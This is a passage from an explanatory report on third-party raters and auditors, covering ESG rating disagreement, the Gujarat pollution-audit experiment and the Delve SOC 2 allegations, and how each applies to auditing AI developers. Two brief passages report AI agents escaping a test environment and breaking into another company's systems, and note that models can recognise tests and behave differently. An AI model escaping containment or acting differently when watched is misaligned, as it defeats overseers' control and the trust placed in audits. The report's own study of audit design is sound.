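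The correlation for credit ratings was 0.99, though it came from data in a 1998 study, with letter grades converted to numbers. A *Wall Street Journal* comparison cited in *Peer Groups Matter* found that one rater's scores accounted for 82% of the variation in another's for credit ratings and 13% for ESG ratings. A correlation of 0.54 corresponds to 29% on that measure.

If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.54 means that an investor choosing the best companies would find only about 35% of one rater's top tenth in another's. At a correlation of 0.99, the overlap would be about 90%.

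To find the causes, Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water, lobbying and product safety. They averaged each rater's indicators within a category and estimated how much weight the rater gave to each category. The averages and estimated weights together reproduced the original ratings well, so the researchers could divide the disagreement between each pair of raters into three parts.

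| Source of disagreement | What differs | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The indicators used to judge the same matter | 56% |
| Scope | Which matters count at all | 38% |
| Weights | How much each matter counts | 6% |

MSCI has a large influence on these averages. Unlike the others, it also scores how relevant each issue is to a particular company, which counts as a difference in scope. Without the five pairs that include MSCI, the averages are 67% for measurement, 23% for scope and 10% for weights. Under an alternative statistical method, scope was as important as measurement. The exact split is uncertain, but weights contributed little either way.

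Raters disagreed even about facts anyone could look up. Their data on whether the same person was chair and chief executive had a correlation of only 0.59. On lobbying, companies that scored well with Sustainalytics tended to score badly with Moody's ESG.

Averaging several ratings is a less effective way to cancel out these errors because the errors are not independent. A rater that scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in others, and this halo effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. This may be because a single analyst often covers the whole company, so a good general impression affects every score.

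### Two scores for one AI developer

Suppose two raters grade the same AI developer on "safety testing". Rater A checks whether the developer has a written policy of testing every model before release. It has one, with named managers and a schedule, so Rater A gives it 90 out of 100. Rater B looks at the test results. The latest model helped with dangerous requests more often than most competing models, so Rater B gives the developer 40.

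Both raters also give data security a score of 70. Rater A weights the two subjects equally, for an overall score of 80. Rater B gives safety testing 70% of the weight, for an overall score of 49. If Rater B switched to equal weights, its overall score would rise only to 55. Weights therefore account for 6 of the 31 points between the raters, and measurement accounts for the other 25. If one rater also scored protection for whistleblowers, scope would be another source of disagreement.

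Each score accurately reflects what its rater measures, and a buyer may have good reason to ask whether a policy exists. But if the developer kept the policy and ignored its test results, Rater A's score would stay at 90. A buyer would learn little about either the policy or the model from the average of the two safety-testing scores, 65.

### When companies disclose more

Christensen and colleagues found that ESG raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. They studied 5,637 companies between 2004 and 2016, using ratings from MSCI, Thomson Reuters and Sustainalytics and a Bloomberg score for how much each company disclosed. Credit ratings show the opposite pattern, with agencies disagreeing more often about opaque borrowers.

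Companies that disclose a lot may differ from others in many ways, so Christensen and colleagues also studied what happened when countries or stock exchanges made ESG disclosure compulsory. Raters' disagreement about the affected companies tended to rise compared with their disagreement about companies elsewhere.

Their explanation is that raters fill gaps with similar rules of thumb. If most of an industry reports a figure and one company does not, raters are likely to assume that the company performs badly. If few companies report it, raters are likely to assume that its performance is average. But raters have to use their own judgment to interpret a published figure. An AI developer that says nothing about its tests might get the same low mark from two raters. If it reports that its model refused 92% of dangerous requests, one rater might compare that with a competitor's 85% and the other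 with a target of 99%.

Agreement between raters is a poor test of a rating's quality, because raters who all assume the worst about a company that discloses nothing will agree without knowing much about it. The version of *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?* later published in *The Accounting Review* adds that raters disagree more about outcomes than about policies. A rater that wants to avoid contradicting its competitors may therefore find it safer to check policies, even if outcomes matter more.

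Other evidence suggests that disclosure can reduce disagreement. *Can Corporate ESG Reports Clear Up ESG Ratings Confusion?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes research in which raters disagreed less about companies that published ESG reports. Raters also agreed more about companies that applied the Global Reporting Initiative's reporting standards at an advanced level. These companies chose to report, so they may have been easier to rate anyway. But both sets of findings could be right, because more information leaves more room for interpretation unless it follows a common format, which reduces that room.

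### Refinitiv's rewritten scores

Raters must also decide how to score missing information, and some of their rules reward disclosure directly. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon learned from S&P that some raters never give a good score for an unanswered question in their questionnaires, however well the company performs.

In April 2020 Refinitiv began giving companies zero instead of 0.5 on certain measures that they did not report. If a company's injury rate would earn it 0.2, it did better under the old rule by not publishing the rate, but under the new rule it gains 0.2 by publishing. The change gives even weak companies a reason to disclose, which sellers of poor products often lack. But a company can raise its score this way without reducing injuries.

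Refinitiv also applied its new method to past years. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*, compared the September 2018 and September 2020 copies of the data for the same companies from 2011 to 2017. The median overall score was 18% lower in the newer copy, and the median environmental score was 44% lower. Only 70% of the entries in the top tenth were the same in both copies.

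The rewriting also made the scores appear to predict stock returns. In the original data, companies with higher environmental and social scores did not earn higher returns afterwards, but in the rewritten data, a score one standard deviation higher went with returns 0.94 percentage points higher per year. Investors could not have earned this extra return, because they did not have the rewritten scores at the time. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner think Refinitiv's incentives are a plausible cause of the rewriting. Investors choose ESG raters partly by how well their scores predict returns, so a rater gains if its old scores look more predictive.

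Refinitiv had announced the 2020 change, but it continued to revise old scores without notice. Over six weeks in early 2021, 86% of the historical scores changed, although the underlying data changed for only 6% of companies. Some scores may have changed automatically when Refinitiv corrected another company's data, because it ranks companies against others in their sector or country. The revisions fit the suspected motive but do not prove it. In January 2021 Refinitiv began to offer records of the scores as they stood on earlier dates, for an additional subscription.

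Researchers still disagree about whether ESG ratings predict returns. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that the ratings are noisy but contain a useful signal, especially about returns. Alves, Krueger and van Dijk (2025) examined more than 16,000 stocks in 48 countries, using ratings from seven providers, and found very little evidence of a relationship between ratings and returns. If they are right, the link in Refinitiv's rewritten data looks even more like a product of the rewriting.

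Customers who buy scores for AI developers could run into the same problem. If a rater lowers a developer's past scores after an accident, the rater will seem to have predicted the accident. Outsiders can judge the rater's record only if someone has kept dated copies of the original scores.

### Better conduct or better reporting

ESG ratings give companies a financial reason to improve. Investors move money towards funds that hold highly rated companies, and a better rating can make green bonds easier to sell. But a company can raise its rating by changing either what it does or what it reports, and publishing a new report usually costs less than cutting a factory's pollution.

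*ESG Ratings Management* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia) finds that companies improve their reported performance on the criteria that a rater weights more heavily. Companies evidently pay attention to what raters reward, but the paper finds no evidence of real change behind these improvements, which appear cosmetic.

A study may miss real improvements because new equipment or safer working practices can take years to show results. Disclosure can also be valuable even if conduct stays the same at first, because employees, journalists and regulators can use a published injury rate. Still, the evidence that ratings change reporting is stronger than the evidence that they change conduct. High ratings that come from commercial or ownership ties further weaken the incentive to improve conduct, since the company has already received the reward.

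Disagreement among raters also weakens the incentive to improve. A company that cuts its emissions may raise its score with one rater but not another, so it cannot be sure that the investment will pay off. Requiring all raters to use the same method would give companies a clearer target, but Berg, Jay and colleagues oppose this because it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate. An AI developer would face the same choice between easy and difficult improvements. It could raise its score with Rater A by writing a policy, but it would need a safer model or an easier test to raise its score with Rater B.

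### Europe's rules for ESG raters

The EU regulation has applied since 2 July 2026, according to Matheson's *ESG Ratings Regulation Latest Developments*. ESG raters based in the EU must get authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises financial markets. Small EU raters can register instead and follow lighter rules for up to three years. Raters based elsewhere need one of three forms of approval, such as a European Commission decision that their home country's rules are equivalent. ESMA can fine a rater up to 10% of its annual turnover, and the fine must be at least as large as any financial benefit from the breach.

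The regulation also bars an ESG rating company from selling consulting, issuing credit ratings or auditing accounts. Such a company may offer investment, banking or insurance services with safeguards, and may run benchmarks if ESMA approves. Analysts may not negotiate fees with the companies they rate.

But the ban on other activities applies only to the rating company, so another company in the same group can still issue credit ratings. The favouritism that Li and colleagues found could continue, because the parent would still profit from keeping its credit-rating clients. Raters have a general duty to stop their business interests from impairing their independence, and ESMA's enforcement of that duty may matter more than the formal separation.

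Raters must publish their methods and main assumptions, but can withhold trade secrets. They must give separate environmental, social and governance ratings, or disclose the weights behind a combined one. They must state whether a rating concerns financial risk to the company, the company's effect on the world, or both. A similar statement for AI ratings would let buyers distinguish risk to the customer from risk to the public.

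A company has at least two working days to point out factual errors before its first rating comes out. After that, the rater may change the rating only according to its published method. This should make unexplained revisions like Refinitiv's harder, although a rater could still publish a new method and apply it to past years.

The regulation deliberately leaves the choice of method to the raters. Publishing the weights will help users understand differences in weighting, the smallest of the three sources of disagreement. Users should also learn more about each rating's scope and indicators, but two authorised raters can still measure the same thing differently.

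### Would the rules cover a company that grades AI developers?

Under the regulation, an ESG rating is an opinion or score on environmental, social, human rights or governance factors that uses an established method and defined rating categories, whatever the rater calls it. It can cover a single factor, and the company need not have asked for it. The definition does not mention AI, but a grade for how a developer's board oversees risk, or for the harm its models do to the public, fits the wording fairly well.

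All six ESG raters in *Aggregate Confusion* scored product safety, and four scored privacy and information technology. A company that grades AI developers on these subjects would therefore have some difficulty arguing that they are not social or governance factors. It is less certain that a narrow technical score for network security measures such a factor.

| What the grader does | Likely position under the regulation |
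|---|---|
| Sells graded scores of developers' governance or social impact to EU investors, companies or public bodies | Covered |
| Scores AI models only, without rating the developer | Probably not covered, since the rated item must be an organisation, a financial instrument or a financial product |
| Produces ratings only for certification, not for investment decisions | Exempt |
| Publishes free grades as a nonprofit, for non-commercial purposes | Exempt, unless it charges developers for being rated or users for access |
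| Writes a private rating for one customer | Exempt if the rating is not for publication or distribution |

A grader that sold to purchasing departments instead of investors might still be covered by the regulation. Companies also use ESG ratings in procurement and supply chains, as the regulation's text recognizes, and under it ESMA should take account of the difference when it supervises raters. Where the rater is based matters more. A commercial rater based in the EU is covered if it publishes its ratings on a website, while one based in the United States is covered only if it distributes them in the EU through subscriptions or other contracts.

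An AI rater covered by the regulation would have to explain its method and control its conflicts of interest. It could still give a developer a high grade for having a testing policy, whatever the tests found, as long as it disclosed that it was grading the existence of the policy.

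## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: an experiment in who chooses and pays

Investors can check a credit rating against defaults only years later, and can hardly check an ESG rating at all. Factory pollution is easier to check, because a second team can sample the same pipe a few days after the first. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) used this kind of repeat sampling in a two-year randomised experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. The experiment, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when factories can no longer choose and pay their own auditors.

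### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. In the class of factories studied, each factory hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, took air and water samples, and sent its report to the factory and the regulator.

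The court tried to limit conflicts of interest. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to be recertified every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. An auditor caught filing a false report could lose its certificate, and a factory that filed no audit could lose its water and electricity.

Low audit prices were a sign that these safeguards were not working. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost an estimated 40,000 rupees, or about $800. Factories reported paying 24,000 on average, and both auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have been taking all the samples. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them. Factory owners sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished, on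 the grounds that the regulator never followed them up.

### Readings just under the limit

Near the end of the experiment, the researchers had engineering colleges repeat the auditors' measurements at a sample of factories still under the old system. The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same points, and the auditors did not know that anyone would check.

The legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in boiler smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of it. In the backchecks, only 19% of factories were in that range and 59% were over the limit.

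The backcheck readings did not bunch just under the limit as the auditors' readings did. They would have if the bunching had an innocent cause, such as factories cleaning up just enough to comply or the regulator setting the limit where most factories could barely meet it. The backchecks also found more very clean factories than the auditors did, probably because it was cheaper for auditors to write down a number just under the limit than to measure and document a very low one.

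Across all pollutants, about 56% of the backcheck readings were within the limits, compared with about 85% of the auditors' readings. From this difference, the researchers estimate that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely reported compliance.

### Four changes to the auditor's job

The experiment covered all 473 factories that the researchers found eligible for these audits in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. In 2009 and 2010, 233 of them came under new rules and 240 stayed under the old ones.

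Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool raised for the study. The fee covered the cost of an average audit plus a small profit, and it did not depend on what the auditor found.

The engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a backcheck, but the visits were unannounced. The colleges were certified to audit a different class of factory, so they did not compete with the auditors they checked.

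In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The researchers calculated how far each auditor's readings were, on average across pollutants, from the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000.

### More honest reports and less pollution

| Result | Old rules | New rules |
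|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, though auditors under the new rules still reported too many factories as just under the limit. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading at a factory under the new rules, so better auditors do not explain the change. Guaranteed work did not make the auditors careless, the danger Mandel saw in assigning credit rating agencies, but these auditors knew that a second team might check their readings.

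About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories themselves, including those that had filed no audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, but the reduction in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL, a research centre that Duflo directed, puts the overall reduction at 28% in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, but the journal article reports it only in standard deviations.

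The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories. Biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution, is one example. At factories that did not send their waste water on for further treatment, it averaged 191 milligrams per litre, and the limit was 30. A fall of 0.30 standard deviations, or about 61 milligrams per litre, would still leave the average at more than four times the limit.

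The regulator was also more likely to penalize the dirtiest factories severely. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10% of cases for readings up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% for readings above ten times the limit. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the measured effect, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers argue against capping because these factories had records of violations and other samples from them were also very dirty.

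### Which change mattered most

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show whether changing how auditors were chosen, paid or checked mattered most. The 473 factories were too few to test each change separately. The researchers also thought that some of the changes would fail alone. An auditor on a higher fee could keep the extra money and still write a false report, and an auditor facing backchecks might still want a reputation for leniency if factories hired the auditors.

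The experiment also provides some evidence about the separate parts of the new rules. When auditors under these rules began to be paid for accuracy in the second year, the pollution they reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the existing trend. This comparison is weaker than the main one because all of these auditors got the bonus scheme at the same time. Under the old rules, auditors became more accurate after a surprise backcheck at one of their factories, which suggests that checking has an effect even when the factory chooses and pays the auditor.

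In Italy, mayors appointed the auditors of their own municipalities until a 2011 reform introduced random assignment. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli 2022) found that municipalities with randomly assigned auditors improved their budget surpluses and repaid more debt. The gains were largest where auditors had been most at risk of capture. They also increased with the auditors' expertise, so a random draw that ignores expertise could lose some of the benefit.

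None of this isolates the effect of who pays. The evidence from credit ratings, where issuer payment raised S&P's grades, does not isolate it either, because issuers who pay can usually also choose the rating agency.

### More inspections, little more compliance

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a second experiment, run alongside the first, in which the researchers worked with the regulator to double the rate of government inspections at randomly chosen factories. Compliance rose only slightly. The 2014 version of the paper reported that these factories were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for violations, but that the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, those emitting at least five times the limit.

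The regulator inspected half of the factories less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They also find that the regulator knew too little about which factories were polluting, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

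Random assignment is therefore a useful way to choose auditors, but choosing at random which companies to check can be wasteful. The inspection experiment also shows that the number of visits or citations is a poor measure of harm.

### What Gujarat kept

In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state. Software now matches auditors to factories, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can choose who audits which factory. Factories pay a fixed fee for the audit, according to J-PAL, whereas in the experiment they paid nothing. Duflo, quoted in J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, said that the state was adopting "key components" of the tested system.

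Ten years later, in August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the national Environment Audit Rules, which require auditors to be assigned to projects at random. But the rules also list audits assigned by the company itself among auditors' duties. They leave fees to later guidelines, so they do not themselves require independent payment.

### Appointing and paying an AI auditor

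A public body could appoint AI auditors too, but random assignment would do less than it did in Gujarat. The experiment had 42 audit firms for hundreds of factories in its first year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on evaluating frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. With five developers and five qualified auditors, a yearly draw would send an auditor back to the same developer every five years on average. The reform would still be useful because the developer could not pick or dismiss its auditor. The public body could match auditors to developers by expertise and keep them in place for several years, since learning how a developer works takes time.

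Central payment should transfer to AI more easily, because it does not depend on having many developers. Rules in other industries often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful once a single client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay below such a threshold with so few developers to audit. A central pool would remove auditors' direct dependence on the developers they audit, even if developers had to fund it through a levy. As in Gujarat, the fee would need to cover the real cost of the work, which for AI includes a lot of computing power.

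Neither reform helps much if the auditor cannot get the evidence it needs. Gujarat's auditors had to describe a factory's production process in their reports, but they measured its pollution at the chimney and outflow. An AI auditor may need access that exposes trade secrets just to take its measurements. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Investigators drawn at random and paid from a central pool would have faced the same limits, so auditors also need a right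 of access when they are appointed.

### Can a second team check the first?

Backchecks work for AI when someone else can repeat the test behind the first auditor's result. A second team could ask the same version of a model the same dangerous questions and compare the answers. Developers complicate this by updating models without notice, and Brundage and colleagues report that even the timing of requests can change results. The developer would have to preserve the exact version that the first auditor tested.

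The access a backcheck needs depends on what it is checking. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits by training small neural networks to act as auditors. When the auditors estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people, more queries and computing power helped more than access to the model's internal workings. But that access was decisive when the developer might be substituting the model's answer to a different question. Both tests used small classifiers, so the results may not hold for frontier models.

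Audits are also more reliable when they are a surprise. Gujarat's ordinary audits were scheduled in advance, so factories could switch on their filters for the day. AI models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, and a developer can give a known auditor special treatment. A second team could test the model through ordinary customer accounts, much as anonymous testers pose as customers at garages that test exhausts, but it would need legal protection if its tests broke the developer's terms of use.

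The 20% rate of backchecks would be too low for AI audits. An auditor in Gujarat who falsified ten readings, each with an independent 20% chance of a backcheck, would have had only an 11% chance of avoiding a backcheck on all ten. An AI auditor who does one audit a year and falsifies it would have an 80% chance of avoiding one. A regulator would need to recheck part of every audit, which is feasible with so few developers.

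The second team must also not be prone to the same mistakes as the first. Shared mistakes are a particular problem when both teams use AI to do the checking. Under the formula in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, two checkers that each miss a fault 20% of the time will both miss it 4% of the time if their errors are independent, but 12% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding more checkers never makes the group worth more than two independent ones.

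Much of an AI developer's safety process cannot be measured twice in this way. A second auditor can read the same policy and interview the same staff, but neither auditor can measure whether managers would stop a profitable release. There is also no agreed standard for judging the evidence, comparable to the pollution limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

Paying auditors for accuracy is therefore the hardest part of the experiment to copy. It could work for repeatable tests, but an auditor whose bonus depended on those tests would have a reason to neglect the questions that need judgment. The factories' response may not carry over to AI developers either. The dirtiest factories reduced their pollution because the regulator could cut off their electricity, and a truthful report on an AI developer will have a similar effect only if someone is able and willing to act on it.

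## SOC 2 reports and the Delve allegations

A company that wants a SOC 2 report chooses and pays its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the reform. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a set of reports that the AICPA, the main professional body for American accountants, established in 2011. Only a firm of certified public accountants (CPAs) can issue a SOC 2 report. In March 2026 an anonymous writer alleged that Delve, a start-up that sells software for preparing these reports, had been writing the auditors' conclusions. Delve denies this.

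### From a list of controls to an opinion

The company first decides which of its systems the report will cover. Security is the standard subject, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether a system handles data completely and correctly). The AICPA publishes criteria for each subject, which are broad goals such as letting only authorised people into a system. The company chooses its own measures, called controls, to meet them. For example, a control might require managers to cancel a departing employee's access within a day.

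The company then describes its system in writing, lists its controls and hires a CPA firm to test them. To check that departing employees lose their access, the auditor might pick ten of the 40 people who left during the year and compare each one's last day with the date their access ended. If two of them kept their access for a week after leaving, the auditor records an exception. A report can contain a few exceptions and still give a "clean" overall opinion.

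In a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls were well designed on a single date. In a Type II report, the auditor also judges whether they worked over a period, often three months to a year. For example, an auditor preparing a Type I report could confirm that the company had a procedure for cancelling access, but would check whether managers followed it only for a Type II report.

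In a SOC 2 report, the company writes the description of its system and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The auditor must write the opinion, the tests and the results. The auditor gives an opinion, not a certificate, although vendors like to call themselves "SOC 2 certified". Amato discusses this difference in *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, on the *Journal of Accountancy* podcast.

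### Why buyers ask for a report they may not read

Many AI vendors are young companies that want access to a customer's private data, and a SOC 2 report is a familiar way to show that someone has looked at their security. In June 2026 Scytale, which sells compliance software, put up billboards during New York's Tech Week telling start-ups that their next customer would ask for one. Constantin (2026), in *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing deals*, reported that AI start-ups were losing business because they lacked a report. The article focuses on Scytale's campaign, and Scytale makes money when start-ups believe this claim.

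Evidence on how many buyers read the reports is anecdotal. Clarence Chio, who runs a company that assesses vendors' risks, argues that buyers demand a SOC 2 report, then relax and move on once they have it. Writing from the seller's side in *Delve*, the company's anonymous critic DeepDelver (2026) says that quite a few large customers never opened the report, but others asked for the documents behind it, such as the latest risk assessment.

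SOC 2 reports are long and technical, and a buyer's staff may mainly need to show that each vendor has one on file. If buyers check only that a report exists, a vendor gains nothing by paying for a strict auditor.

KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) advises buyers to examine a report's scope, the rigour of its tests and its findings. The accounting firm AAFCPAs looks up the record of any auditor it does not know. It is also somewhat suspicious of reports that list no exceptions, because most organisations have some, according to its *SOC Reports* (2026). Both firms stand to gain from demand for careful audits, but buyers can follow the advice without hiring either.

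### What a promise of speed does to an audit

Dozens of companies now sell compliance automation platforms, which help a client prepare for a SOC 2 audit. The software connects to the client's systems, collects evidence such as access settings, and puts it in one place for the auditor. This can replace many screenshots and spreadsheets. Even accountants who worry about the platforms welcome this way of collecting evidence, according to *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, a February 2026 article in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy.

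Some platforms promise "compliance" in weeks or even hours, though most are not CPA firms and cannot give an opinion. Software can speed up the collection of evidence, but a three-month Type II report still has to cover three months. A platform that promises a clean report by a certain date is promising a result that depends on the auditor's judgment.

Some platforms also refer clients to accounting firms in their own networks, which gives the auditor a second party to please. Suppose a platform sends an auditor 200 clients a year who each pay $2,000. An auditor that refuses to give one of them a clean opinion may lose that client's $2,000, but if the platform then stops sending clients, the auditor loses $400,000 a year. The banks that arranged mortgage deals had similar power over credit rating agencies.

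### What the leaked drafts contained

Delve raised $32 million in July 2025. In late December, someone anonymously emailed hundreds of its customers to say that a Delve spreadsheet linking to their draft audit reports had been open to the public. DeepDelver, who worked for one of these customers, analysed the leaked files with people from other customers and published the results in March 2026. The files included 494 draft SOC 2 reports, of which 259 were Type II.

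DeepDelver found the same clumsy sentence, about software that scans employees' devices, in 493 draft reports. People have often repeated a broader claim, that 493 of the 494 reports were nearly identical. The sentence came from the description of the client's system, where the client and its adviser are allowed to use a template. The repetition suggests that Delve's clients described their security in copied wording, some of which may have been false, but it does not show that the auditors failed to test anything.

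The auditors' sections of the drafts are more damaging. All 259 Type II drafts recorded the same test results and stated that the auditor could not test certain controls because the client had had no security incidents, no significant changes of key staff and no departing customers during the period. If each company had a 99% chance of losing no customers in three months, which is a generous assumption, the chance that 259 unconnected companies all lost none would be about 7%. With the same odds for staff changes and security incidents, the chance that none of the three happened at any company would be about 1 in 2,500.

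The drafts also listed cybersecurity insurance as a control, but the test result next to it was about security incidents. Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had filled in the description of its own system. One had the cover of the audit firm Accorian and the licence number of another firm, Accorp. DeepDelver concludes that Delve generated the reports from a master template and that the auditors signed them without reviewing the evidence.

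Drafts alone cannot prove this, because an auditor might have rewritten the conclusions before signing. DeepDelver compared the draft and final reports of two named companies, found no difference except a digital signature, and says the same is true of the others. The post also compares the auditor's claims with what staff knew about their own company. The standard results stated that the auditor had checked agreements signed by a sample of new contractors and that backups ran daily, but the company had no contractors and did not back up its data daily. This comparison is close to a backcheck, and it would be strong evidence of a false report if a named person confirmed it.

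### Prices too low for the work

Delve asked DeepDelver's company for $15,000 for a SOC 2 report. It lowered the price to $13,000, then to $6,000 when the company mentioned a competitor. For $6,000, Delve also offered an ISO 27001 certificate, which covers information security, and 200 hours of penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system. Even if the full $6,000 had gone to the testing, it would have paid only $30 an hour. DeepDelver's company says it never received the test and that Delve told it an automated scan was enough.

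DeepDelver also approached the auditors directly. A director of Gradient, the firm said to handle most of Delve's ISO 27001 audits, offered to arrange ISO 27001 and SOC 2 audits for less than $2,000 in total, with Accorp doing the SOC 2 work. For both audits together, $2,000 would pay for about 13 hours of work at $150 an hour, or 80 hours at $25 an hour. DeepDelver alleges that both firms work mainly from India, where the lower rate is more realistic. Good software can also save an auditor time. A low price is therefore a weaker sign of fraud here than in Gujarat, where the researchers had an estimate of what the measurements cost.

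DeepDelver's company spent about four hours on the whole process, plus two hours per employee, mostly accepting forms that Delve had already filled in. The company later needed more than 200 hours to do the same work properly.

### Delve's answer

Delve published a denial, *Response to Misleading Claims*, within days. In it, the company says that it does not issue reports. It says that it gives auditors access to the evidence and customers a draft to edit, and that licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final report. Customers may use their own auditor or one from Delve's network, according to the company. Delve argues that reports will naturally share structure and language because most platforms offer a fixed set of controls, and it adds that auditors supplied the report templates.

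| Subject | DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Draft reports | They contained the auditor's conclusions before anyone had tested anything | Customers edit the drafts, and only auditors issue final opinions |
| Audit firms | They approved reports without reviewing the evidence | They are independent, accredited and used by other platforms |
| Similar wording | Delve copied one template for every client | Shared standards produce similar reports |
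| Board minutes and forms | Delve supplied records of meetings that never happened | They were templates for customers to correct and complete |

Delve accepts that it produced draft reports and supplied pre-filled minutes. Its point about shared standards is a fair answer to the 493 matching drafts but a much weaker answer to the test results. A common standard can explain why 259 companies have the same control, but not why the same unusual thing happened to all of them.

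In early April, Karun Kaushik, Delve's chief executive and co-founder, apologised to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* and wrote that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard. Delve had begun removing audit firms from its network, offered free repeat audits, and halted any automation that touched the auditors' work. A company might take these steps to calm its customers even if every report was sound, though the last one concerns the practice at the centre of the allegations.

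Kaushik also called the leak a cyberattack by someone who had bought Delve's service under false pretences. In December he had told customers that a human error made the spreadsheet public, according to an email that DeepDelver reproduces. Both accounts could be true. Delve treats the spreadsheet as its own, so how it leaked matters for judging the leaker's conduct but is of little help in judging whether the reports were accurate.

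### Customers leave and plaintiffs sue

Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that three of Delve's customers, the AI companies Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x, announced that they were moving to rival platforms while the allegations were still unproven. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed it from its programme. Co-founder Selin Kocalar described this as "parting ways", according to The Tech (2026), the student newspaper of MIT, where Delve's founders had studied.

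The allegations reached the courts through a hack at another company. LiteLLM is a free software library that programmers use to connect their products to AI models. In March 2026, attackers took over the account that publishes it and released two versions with hidden code for stealing passwords and keys. These versions were available for about 40 minutes. Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data for AI developers, was one of the companies affected. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor had confirmed a major data breach.

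BerriAI, the company behind LiteLLM, had obtained its SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certificate through Delve. On 5 April, two plaintiffs sued Mercor, BerriAI and Delve in a proposed class action in a federal court in Texas. According to the news and reference site ComplianceHub.Wiki, their complaint alleges that Delve fabricated at least 494 reports. The leak contained the same number of SOC 2 drafts, so the complaint probably repeats DeepDelver's evidence without adding to it. After the breach, LiteLLM left Delve and announced that it would seek new certification through Vanta, a competitor.

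Even if the plaintiffs prove that BerriAI's report was false, they will have trouble linking it to the theft. Mercor was not a Delve customer, and a good auditor might have tested how BerriAI protected its publishing account without finding the weakness the attackers used. When ComplianceHub.Wiki reviewed the case in April 2026, no court had found any of the defendants liable. No court or regulator is known to have determined whether Delve's reports were false.

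IANS warns in *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) that companies that relied on flawed certifications could also be liable. A start-up that sent customers a false description of its security signed that description itself, even if someone else wrote it.

### Weaknesses that would remain without Delve

If Delve wrote the auditor's conclusions, as alleged, that was unusual. DeepDelver, who had used other platforms, had never heard of one that did so. But accountants were complaining about copied reports before the allegations appeared. In the Journal of Accountancy's February article, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman described reports so alike that only the client's logo differed. The compliance blogger jcmunera wrote that nothing in the structure of the alleged scheme was new to people who assess companies for a living. Established auditors have a reason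 to complain because they lose business to cheap competitors, but anyone with five of the reports could check their claim.

Delve says in its defence that other platforms use the same audit firms. If those firms did sign reports without reading them, they may also have done so for clients who never dealt with Delve.

Even a strict auditor's report can contain untested claims. Lovable's report came from Prescient Assurance, which DeepDelver considers a serious firm and which wrote tests specific to Lovable. But the description of Lovable's system reportedly contained Delve's standard text, including security measures that Prescient had not tested. A buyer who reads only the description could assume those measures were audited. The list of controls and test results shows which measures the auditor examined.

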